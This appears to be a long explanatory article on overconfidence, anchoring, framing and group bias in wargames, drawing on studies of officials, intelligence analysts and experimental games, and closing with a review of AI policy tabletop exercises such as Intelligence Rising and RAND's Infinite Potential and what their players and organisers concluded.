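The officials also leaned towards believing whatever the survey asked them about. Statements to which they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points, compared with 33 points at the other end of the scale. This could have been an accident of wording, so Friedman tested it with opposite statements. For example, he asked some officials, chosen at random, to estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the chance that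 ISIS had killed more. The two statements cannot both be true, so the average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions they added up to 110% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them.

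An error of this size could change a decision. Suppose the team in the halt example would answer 13% when asked how likely the system was to be dangerous, but 97% when asked how likely it was to be safe. The first answer is above the 10% threshold for halting, while the second implies a 3% chance of danger, which is below it. Whether the team halted would then depend on how the question was worded. Friedman advises officials to divide the probability among all the possibilities instead of rating one alone.

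Most of the survey questions were about present facts, whereas wargame players mostly have to predict. The study also included 2,546 forecasts, and the officials were even more overconfident about those, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. They did no better when they expressed their confidence in words instead of numbers, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

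### The two-minute briefing

Friedman also tested whether a short briefing would reduce overconfidence. Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read the briefing, and 643 others did not. It included a graph of how overconfident earlier participants had been and explained that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Those who read it scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not, an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

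Both scores are still worse than 0.250. The briefing did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones, since Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. The average distance between the officials' answers and 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23.

Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, let alone the next wargame. Friedman notes that some training may only make people careful for the moment. Experienced people may stay overconfident partly because they lack feedback. Every cohort told Friedman that they had never received this kind of information about their own judgement.

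Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suspect that warning analysts only about overconfidence mostly makes them lower their stated certainty across the board, until they become underconfident. The officials in Friedman's surveys were overconfident enough to lower their certainty a lot before that became a problem, but the same warning could harm the judgment of people who are already well calibrated.

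### Confidence and attacks in games

An earlier experiment by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), found evidence that confidence affects play. In wargames run over a network, men and women played political leaders trying to resolve a dispute. The men, but not the women, were overconfident about their chances of success. Players who were more overconfident were also more likely to attack their opponents.

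This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. A player who meant to attack from the outset may have become more optimistic as a result. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) also caution in *Dead Certain* that players in the 2006 games may simply have been trying to win a competition, and might choose differently if they were looking for the best policy.

They therefore gave 130 men, most of them students in California, three crises on paper: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. Working alone, each man chose between some form of concession, negotiation and attack, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive policies, as did the more conservative men. But the experiment measured confidence and not overconfidence, because nobody could find out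 whether any of the policies would have worked.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report a game much more like professional wargaming, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. A neighbour of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in one of the state's regions and claimed the territory. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

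The designers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber exploit that could break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and cut off its ability to launch. They also randomly varied whether the team learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and some had neither. The handouts described the two in almost the same words. Each attack had a high probability of success, but its effect would last for an unknown time.

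Many theorists expected vulnerable states to strike first, out of fear of losing control of their weapons. No team did so for that reason. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams with only the exploit included nuclear weapons in their plans, compared with 11% of those with both the exploit and the vulnerability, and none of the others. If the teams were split evenly between the four conditions, 21% is about six teams, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

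A clearer pattern appears in plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, which strategists call counterforce. Forty-three teams described such attacks in their second plan. Twenty relied on the cyber exploit alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids, and only four planned to attack without it.

Schneider and colleagues assigned the exploit at random, so the comparison between teams is good evidence that having it changed their plans. Whether the players were overconfident is less clear. Their handout told them the exploit would probably work, and the game had no opponent or adjudicator to prove them wrong. A cabinet that fears a nuclear attack may have good reason to try something that will probably prevent one. Players also did not always downplay their own weakness. In the first scenario, about 60% of players whose teams had only the vulnerability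 said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons.

Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the teams that had no exploit. Just over 30% of them included one in their second plan, and many made it central, although the game materials gave them no details of any such weapon. Some vulnerable teams also gave launch authority to junior commanders or automatic systems so that a cyberattack couldn't stop them from retaliating. Schneider and colleagues think these teams replaced uncertainty with perhaps misplaced certainty.

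Overconfidence would have been easier to judge if each team had also written down its estimate of the chance that the exploit would work. An estimate of 99% would have gone well beyond what the handout supported. A team that wrote 75% and attacked anyway would have been knowingly taking a risk, which may or may not have been wise but isn't overconfidence.

### Evidence on the other side

Some professionals are underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit who covered the Middle East and Africa. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. When the analysts erred, they mostly hedged too much, especially on harder and more important questions. Making the forecasts more extreme,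 for instance by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

About a fifth of the analysts' numerical forecasts were too vague to judge clearly as true or false, and the main analysis leaves these out. To check whether this had made the analysts look better than they were, Mandel and Barnes included the vague cases with partial scores, and the average rose only to 0.090. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. The researchers found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

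Friedman cites two studies of other intelligence records, with mixed results. In one, 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time. In the other, 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

An analyst drafted each Canadian forecast, usually after consulting other experts, and then had to defend it to a manager. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to answer to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious. Friedman's officials, by contrast, worked alone through a list of statements on many subjects, with nothing at stake. Friedman accepts that the survey measures quick intuitions rather than staff work. He argues that they still matter because first impressions influence later analysis and officials often have to decide in a hurry.

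People in this line of work are overconfident when they judge quickly and nobody checks them, but the Canadian evidence shows that they are not always overconfident when they have time and a critical reader. A wargame team falls between these cases because it argues before it decides, but it may have only minutes, and no manager reviews its estimates. Friedman notes that discussion reduces bias in some groups and increases it in others, particularly when the members already think alike.

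A reviewer can't assume that a given team is overconfident rather than underconfident. Friedman advises people who think something is likely to put its chance closer to 60% than to 90%. If a cautious analyst gives each of a set of events a 75% chance and 90% of them happen, the analyst's Brier score is 0.15² + 0.09, or about 0.11. Following Friedman's advice and saying 60% would worsen the score to 0.18.

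Another objection accepts that people are overconfident but denies that this always hurts them. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, built a computer model of 50 states on a grid of provinces. In each round, a state attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, provided it estimates its chance of winning at more than 50%. An overconfident state multiplies its own strength by a number above 1 when deciding whether to fight, but its true strength helps determine who wins. The winner takes a province from the loser.

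Overconfident states ought to die out, because their extra wars are all against stronger opponents. Instead, they usually came to dominate the map. In one typical run, the states that survived overestimated their strength about fourfold, though extreme overconfidence did not pay. The model suggests three reasons:

- Overconfident states fight more often. Many are destroyed, but a few win several wars in a row and become too large to stop.
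- They often attack a weak state at the same time as its other neighbours do, so the victim has to divide its forces.
- They make up for excessive caution. If every state wants a 75% chance of victory before it attacks, an accurate state passes up a war it would win 60% of the time. An overconfident state mistakes the 60% for 75% and goes ahead.

When states were instead willing to attack at worse than even odds, underconfidence worked better. The results also depend on the model's assumptions that states can't form defensive alliances and that every war ends with one side gaining territory. In the halt example or the cyber game, a single disaster could wipe out the gains from many successful gambles.

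The model affects how we should read a winner's record. If a few overconfident players win spectacularly while many others are ruined, the champions of a long competition will tend to be overconfident, and someone who studies only the champions will recommend overconfidence. This is consistent with overconfidence being a false belief that people hold.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers use the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy call overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is expecting to perform better than one does. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one is better than others. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. A memo can expose each error only if the player wrote down the relevant belief before learning the result.

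| Error | What the player writes during play | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | "We'll reach four of our five objectives." | How many the team reached |
| Overplacement | "We'll do better than three-quarters of the teams." | How the other teams did |
| Overprecision | "I'm 90% sure that relief will take two to four days." | How many such ranges contained the true figure |

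A player can make one of these errors while making the opposite of another. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but rate themselves below others. On easy tasks, they do the reverse. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's, so they rely on what they expected beforehand, and do so more when they judge others.

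Suppose the players in a very hard game expected to reach five of ten objectives, but every team reached only one. Before the adjudicator announces the scores, a player senses that things went badly and lowers the estimate for their own team three-quarters of the way from five to one, which gives two. Knowing less about the other teams, the player lowers the estimate for them only halfway, to three. The player has overestimated their own team's result but still thinks it did worse than the others. If every team had reached nine, the same reasoning would give eight for the player's own team and seven for the others. If players were asked in their memos only how they compared with other teams, they would look modest after a hard game.

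Overconfidence is easiest to see in people's forecasts about their own plans. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, medical researchers predicted how trials they were leading would go. On average, they gave a 78.8% chance of recruiting enough patients, but 42.7% of the trials did. They gave a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, but 13.4% did. The researchers knew their projects well and had time to think. A wargame team's forecasts for its own moves are worth comparing with the outcomes in the same way, but over several moves or games, since one failed plan could just be bad luck.

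Overplacement is harder to detect because a reviewer needs other teams that played the same scenario, and ranking those teams by their results brings back the problem of luck. But a reviewer can check a group for overplacement without any results. If 20 teams each predict their rank, their actual ranks must average 10.5 (barring ties), so an average prediction of 7 shows that the teams as a group placed themselves too high, though not which teams did so.

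When two sides play each other, their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. If Blue logs a 70% chance of winning and Red logs 60%, the total is 130%, much as in Friedman's test with opposite statements. In a single game, each side may have good reasons for its estimate that the other can't see. But over many games, the average total should not exceed 100%. If it does, the players as a group are too optimistic, regardless of who wins.

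A reviewer needs a set of answers from a player to detect overprecision. According to Moore and Healy, the ranges people give when they are 90% sure contain the right answer less than half the time. An error that large can show up in just ten ranges, because the chance that five or fewer of a well-calibrated player's ranges would contain the true figure is only about one in 600. This assumes that the ranges are independent, and in a wargame they often aren't. A player who wrongly believes that a bridge is intact may get the arrival of fuel, reinforcements and medical supplies wrong, and a reviewer should count that as closer to one mistake than three.

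A question about a single fact can't separate all three errors. Someone who is too sure that a statement is true has too much faith both in the belief and in their ability to answer correctly. Moore and Healy therefore prefer to ask people about their score on a set of questions. Friedman's survey asked about one statement at a time, so it shows that officials are too certain but can't show that they think too highly of themselves.

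A player's overconfidence in one game is also a poor guide to how they will behave in another. In research Li (2024) presented on a poster, people predicted baseball results, solved visual puzzles and guessed strangers' weights. Those who overestimated or overplaced themselves on one task did not reliably do so on the others. Overprecision may be more consistent, depending on how researchers measure it. If a memo shows that a player was too sure about a cyber exploit, that is only weak evidence that the player is overconfident in general.

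## How do a game's first figures and first speakers steer later moves?

Players might read in a wargame's opening briefing that a rival state will have a dangerous AI system in 18 months, or that an attack has a 30% chance of success. They anchor on such a figure if they then keep their own estimates closer to it than the evidence justifies. They can also anchor on a first impression or on a number the first speaker mentions.

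### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the best-known demonstration that a first figure influences later estimates. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among participants given 10 and 45% among those given 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

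People can also supply their own anchor. In another test, students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product in ascending order. They had time for only the first few multiplications. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320.

Richard Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested a later version of the task on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Participants read one of two true statements, for example that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet or that it is lower than 45,500 feet, and then estimated the actual figure. Anchoring was statistically significant in every sample for all four questions.

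The last column of the table gives the anchoring index, which is the gap between the two average estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. It is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. For the medians in the wheel experiment, it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

| Question | Anchors | Average estimates | Cohen's d | Anchoring index |
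|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 2.42 | 0.47 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 2.23 | 0.52 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 1.17 | 0.25 |

Anchoring effects are unusually large. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average at 0.825 on a scale much like Cohen's d. The average remains large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

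### Why estimates stay close to the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from an anchor, adjust, and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich, in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people tend to adjust too little from starting points they come up with themselves. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start at 0°C and lower the guess only until it seems plausible, which leaves it at the warm end of the plausible range.

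If anchoring happens because people start from a figure and adjust too little, people with less time should end up closer to that figure. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for this effect in four preregistered studies with 898 people and did not find it. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure either half or twice the true length. The high figures raised estimates by 1,567 km on average, but a two-minute limit made no significant difference.

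The four failures are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. In the river study, people with the time limit answered faster but did not report feeling more rushed. Two of the other studies replaced typed numbers with a visual scale or a choice between two options, and anchoring became inconsistent or disappeared, so they can't show much about how time affects it.

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. When people compare something with an anchor, they think of facts that fit the anchor and then base their estimate on those facts. A player who considers whether a rival could build a system in 18 months may think of its new data centres, while one who considers whether it would take ten years may think of its chip shortages.

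Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found that anchoring disappeared when this theory predicts it should. But FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* lists a 2019 study by Harris and colleagues that failed to replicate one of the theory's key results. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified, partly because of later work by Bahník.

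In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, anchoring was stronger when people had a second mental task and weaker when they felt they knew the subject. These results, too, fit adjustment better than selective accessibility, but they fit a "noise" account equally well. In that account, people who know little have a wide range of plausible answers and so can move further towards an anchor. Wargame players are often busy and facing an unfamiliar problem, so they are probably more prone to anchoring than most people.

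### When the first figure deserves weight

Whoever writes a briefing usually has a reason for choosing a number, whereas a wheel of fortune produces one at random. People seem to take account of this difference. The metastudy found less anchoring on less informative figures, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weak or no effects for random ones. In Klein's project, someone who read that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet might reasonably have assumed that the questioner had picked a number close to the true height.

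How far should a player move towards the briefing? Take some invented numbers. A player thinks the rival needs 40 months, with a typical error of 20 months. The briefing says 18 months, with a typical error of 10. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each figure by one over its squared error, so the briefing gets 80% of the weight:

0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 40 = 22.4 months

Moving most of the way to the briefing's figure is therefore correct. If the briefing's typical error were 40 months, the figure should get only 20% of the weight, and the answer would be 35.6 months. Anchoring is any movement beyond the justified amount, and players can't work out that amount unless the briefing explains where its number came from. The designer can also make the date come true in the game, so a player who trusts the 18 months may predict the game correctly even though the figure is wrong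 for the real world.

### How anchors enter a game

In *Do Not Trust Your Gut*, an essay on military strategy, Davitch gives the example of a budget of about $700 million. The next year, people argue about how much to add or subtract, and nobody asks what the force needs. A team's first estimate of an adversary's capability can have the same effect if each turn's discussion begins with "are we still at 18 months?"

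The odds of a single step in a plan can be a less obvious anchor. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red to betting on one red draw from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins only 48% of the time (0.9^7). A team whose plan has seven independent steps, each 90% likely to work, may likewise start from 90% and adjust too little. Players may also underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent safeguards fails, which is 52% if each has a 10% chance of failing.

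An adviser's recommendation can set both the starting figure and the terms of the debate. Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, argues in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* that a leader with one biased adviser will probably come to share the bias, because correcting it would take an enormous amount of study. Opening demands and offers also matter when players bargain, and they significantly affected the final deals in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, a meta-analysis of simulated negotiations.

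The first senior person to speak may also anchor a team, but agreement with a general is hard to interpret. Junior players may have changed their minds or only be deferring (rank can also affect what they write afterwards). Private estimates written before the discussion would help separate the two.

Experiments with crisis professionals have mostly tested individuals. In *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) gave online scenario tasks to 460 members of the public, 50 government and non-profit workers, and 21 crisis experts. The experts were the least biased group, but anchoring and framing still affected them significantly, and they rated themselves as less biased than others. The expert sample was too small to measure their advantage precisely.

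A larger body of evidence comes from studies of lawyers and judges. Palo Alto University summarises a meta-analysis of some 30 years of experiments, which indicates that legal decision-makers anchor on prominent numbers, even arbitrary ones, when they set damages or prison terms. Davitch suggests that expertise may make strategists more prone to anchoring, but the quoted research by Northcraft and Neale found only that expertise did not reduce it much.

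None of these experiments had officers play a wargame. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman's point about the influence of first impressions also rests on earlier research, not on the surveys of officials.

### Framing and confirmation bias

In a framing effect, different wording of the same facts changes people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic problem, a disease will kill 600 people. People tend to prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the same options are worded as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance of no deaths, people tend to choose the gamble. Klein and colleagues found this effect too (d = 0.60), but at about half the original size.

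In the halt example, stopping the deployment is a certain loss of 10, while going ahead is a gamble. A team may therefore lean towards deploying if its briefing describes every outcome as a loss, even if every probability is correct. Nagle believes framing effects are much stronger in short games, where players have little time to examine the risks.

Confirmation bias affects which evidence people look for and believe. Paulus and colleagues describe it as a strong preference for information that supports an earlier decision, even when the opposing information is equally good. An anchored team adjusts its estimate too little after reading a report, while a team with confirmation bias may never ask for the report, or may dismiss it because it contradicts the team's earlier decision.

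The two errors can reinforce each other. Davitch argues that a low early estimate of the troops needed in Iraq made officials more willing to accept assessments that Iraqis would handle much of the post-war work themselves, and that those assessments then made the low estimate seem reasonable.

### What discussion does to a shared error

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) tested whether discussion corrects these mistakes. They ran three large experiments on biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive, including reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it) and a greater willingness to gamble when facing losses.

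In the experiments, groups were as biased as individuals, whether the groups had a leader or decided as equals. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea. The experiments did not cover anchoring, but there is reason to expect a similar result.

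In an invented example, five players each make a random error of about 10 percentage points, and the briefing also raises all five estimates by 10 points. Averaging the estimates reduces the random error to 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, but the 10-point bias from the briefing remains.

A first speaker can reduce even that benefit. If the other four players each move halfway towards the first speaker's number before the team averages, that one estimate gets 60% of the weight instead of 20%, and the random error rises to about 6.3 points. The team can prevent this by having everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks, but that can't remove an error the whole team took from the briefing.

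Friedman explains that discussion can increase bias by suppressing unusual views or through herding, in which members follow one another towards more extreme positions. Nagle recommends that the control team insist on a phase for objections and record the disagreements that debate did not settle. This is practical advice, not an experimental finding. Nagle also suggests running the same scenario with different starting conditions, which comes close to an experiment.

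### A test with matched teams

To test for anchoring, an organiser can give similar teams the same briefing with one number changed. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter on classroom experiments, suggests first asking a separate group for an estimate without an anchor, then setting the two numbers one standard deviation above and below that group's average.

In an invented example, several teams read the halt scenario without any figure and put the chance of danger at 15% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The organiser therefore writes two briefings, one giving the chance as 5% and the other as 25%. The organiser randomly assigns twelve new teams, six to each briefing, because players may arrive with different assumptions, as they did about artificial general intelligence in games at RAND, an American research organisation. Each team writes down its estimate before its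 first move.

| Briefing | Invented team estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14 | 9% |
| 25% | 15, 17, 20, 22, 24, 28 | 21% |

The anchoring index is (21 − 9) / (25 − 5), or 0.6. If the briefing made no difference, random assignment would put the six lowest estimates in the low group only once in 924 times. Halting is the better choice above 10%, so four of the six teams in the low group would deploy the system, while all the teams in the high group would halt.

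The briefing clearly changed the estimates, but the teams may have been right to trust it. The organiser can check by announcing that the figure was a placeholder with no evidence behind it, and asking again. Teams that had used it only as information should drop it, and the two groups' estimates should then differ only by chance. If the averages are 12% and 17%, the 5-point gap is a quarter of the original 20-point difference between the briefings. That gap is much better evidence of anchoring than the first estimates were, although some teams may not have believed the announcement.

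The organiser has to ask both questions before the teams' moves lead them into different situations, because teams that deployed the system will soon have seen different evidence from teams that halted. According to the textbook chapter, 20 people are enough for a classroom demonstration in which everyone answers questions with both high and low anchors. A wargame needs more people because players on a team influence one another, so the whole team counts as one observation.

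### Why one team's record can't settle it

Suppose a reviewer has the decision log of a single team. The team's briefing put the danger at 5%. After the system failed a safety test, the team raised its estimate only to 8%. This may be anchoring, depending on what the team believed about the test.

If 80% of dangerous systems fail the test and 50% of safe ones do, a failure multiplies the odds of danger by 1.6. That raises an estimate of 5% to about 8%, which is where the team ended up. If only 20% of safe systems fail, a failure multiplies the odds by 4, and the estimate should rise to about 17%.

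If the log recorded the second pair of figures, a reviewer could see that the team had revised its estimate too little by its own numbers, but not why. The team may react too weakly to all evidence, or somebody may have raised a good doubt about the test that nobody logged. To identify anchoring, the reviewer would need to know what the team would have estimated if the briefing had given a figure of 25%.

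More records of the same player may not help much in judging how prone that player is to anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that researchers can't reliably measure an individual's susceptibility.

Historical examples of anchoring can also have other explanations. Davitch argues that planners anchored on their first estimate of the American force needed in Iraq, which averaged about 138,000 troops from 2003 to mid-2007 despite growing violence. Davitch also mentions the view that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to show that technology could replace large numbers of troops. Someone with that aim would have resisted sending more, whatever the first estimate had been.

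## Why are decisions in AI scenarios especially hard to judge?

In the halt example, whether the team decided well depends on its 20% estimate of the danger. In a game about resupply or air defence, a reviewer can check such an estimate against the record of real operations. There is no record of how often AI systems far more capable than people turn out to be dangerous, so game designers have to choose the odds themselves. A player who loses may have reasoned badly, or may only disagree with the designers about how dangerous such AI is.

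### The main AI games

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Its four teams usually play the governments of the US and China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides what AI research to pursue, without knowing what the other teams are choosing. The facilitator then works out what happens. A game takes about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped create the exercise. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

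RAND's Infinite Potential games are shorter, and teams don't compete. In many of them, the players act as a committee advising the US president on a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They discuss the crisis, hear a prepared update, and discuss it again. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 games across nine scenarios in about a year, and the responsible group's web page, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, now puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds. RAND has also developed Tsunami, a game about relations between states, which *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes as a way to explore how national leaders might bring AGI into their societies amid economic, military and cultural challenges.

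The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. It also has a tabletop exercise, and its *About Us* page invites other groups to run it. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a session set in January 2028, when a US company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players take roles such as the US government, China, the company's safety team and the AIs themselves. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world.

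| | Intelligence Rising | Infinite Potential | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually 8–12 | 10–16 | About a dozen in one game |
| Length | About 4 hours | 2 hours | 3–4 hours, sometimes longer |
| Time covered by a turn | 2 years | Varies | 1–3 months |
| What settles the results | Facilitator and dice | A script written in advance | Facilitator and dice |

### What players did and what organisers concluded

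Some of the patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report are things anyone in the room could have seen:

- In most games, teams broke rules or promises in secret while criticising others in public.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind in the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.
- A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not.
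- No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

The reasons for this behaviour are less clear. The facilitators think companies cut corners on safety near the end because of the pressure of the race. But a team that delays on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit from the delay, which may be reason enough to go ahead. Some players paused AI development earlier in the game, and the facilitators thought this often led to better endings.

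Other patterns came partly from the rules. Chinese teams found it easier than American ones to nationalise AI companies, but the facilitators had made American attempts pass extra checks, such as one for opposition in Congress. Governments usually lagged behind the companies, but the designers had built the game so that governments would lag unless they acted early. Both rules may be realistic, but when players run into an obstacle that the designers put there, this adds no evidence that the obstacle exists in the real world.

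The three facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge steering the game's stories "both explicitly and implicitly". They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games, but much of the rest depended on memory. Hindsight bias can affect facilitators as well as players, so a war on the last turn may have made earlier tensions seem more ominous than they did at the time. Each facilitator listed observations separately before the three compared them, but they had already been exchanging lessons for years.

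After running these games, the facilitators became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They may be right, but they had mostly watched students, researchers and company staff attack one another in a game with victory conditions.

RAND's records depend less on memory, because a dedicated notetaker writes down the discussion as it happens. Analysts still have to decide which issues were important. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games, and its researchers used an AI tool to combine the notes, then checked the result. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. Many of these players had just heard a scenario about an economic crisis caused by AI, so their warning was to be expected.

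### Advice that depended on beliefs about AGI

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence reports that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. On the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario.

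The players' advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

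How much time players thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that some definitions require AI to match people at every intellectual task, while others focus on its ability to become superhuman quickly. An adviser using the second definition will probably think the company's announcement leaves far less time to act. Two advisers could argue about urgency without noticing that they define AGI differently.

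Different beliefs can justify opposite advice even when everyone reasons well. Suppose two advisers agree that speeding up would cut the chance of China reaching AGI first from 50% to 20% but raise the chance of a disastrous accident by 10 percentage points. Both assign a loss of 100 to such an accident and the same loss to a lasting Chinese advantage. They disagree only about p, the chance that being first would bring a lasting advantage.

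- Expected loss that speeding up avoids: 0.3 × p × 100 = 30p
- Expected loss that speeding up adds: 0.1 × 100 = 10

Speeding up is the better choice only if p is above one third. An adviser who puts p at 60% should recommend it (18 against 10), and one who puts p at 10% should oppose it (3 against 10). A reviewer who calls either adviser wrong is taking a side on the value of p, which no one can yet settle.

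### Downes-Martin's four problems

In *Wargame players don’t know that they don’t know*, Downes-Martin (2009), a professor at the US Naval War College, describes four problems with relying on players' decisions in military games. The same problems arise in games about AI, and some are worse there.

Novices often think they are experts. Downes-Martin cites research in which people in the bottom quarter for competence placed themselves in the second-highest quarter. The imperfect self-knowledge that Moore and Healy describe may explain part of this. A new concept has few experts, so many players in a game about one overrate their knowledge of it. In one game, some players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more new concepts.

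Intelligence Rising attracted well-informed players. In at least 10 games, most worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. But someone who knows how to train an AI model may know little about how China's leaders would react to it, and nobody has governed a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

Downes-Martin recommends asking players to rate their expertise when they register, perhaps testing it, limiting each game to a few new concepts, and bringing the same players back repeatedly so they can learn. Analysts should also consider each team's actual expertise when interpreting its moves. This matters for RAND's Robot Insurgency games, in which all eleven players in one run were current or former US officials, while nine of the twelve in another were junior analysts. The same advice from both groups would not necessarily be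 equally informative about what a real government would do.

People are also poor at predicting their own decisions. Downes-Martin quotes research which found that even introspective people cannot reliably estimate how they would have behaved with different information. Wargame players face a similar problem when they imagine themselves in a future crisis and decide what to do. A player who deploys a risky AI system in a game might be more careful if real lives depended on it, or more reckless if real investors were demanding results. So although no Intelligence Rising team delayed deployment, this is weak evidence about what real companies would do, and it's hard to say whether they would be more or less cautious than the players.

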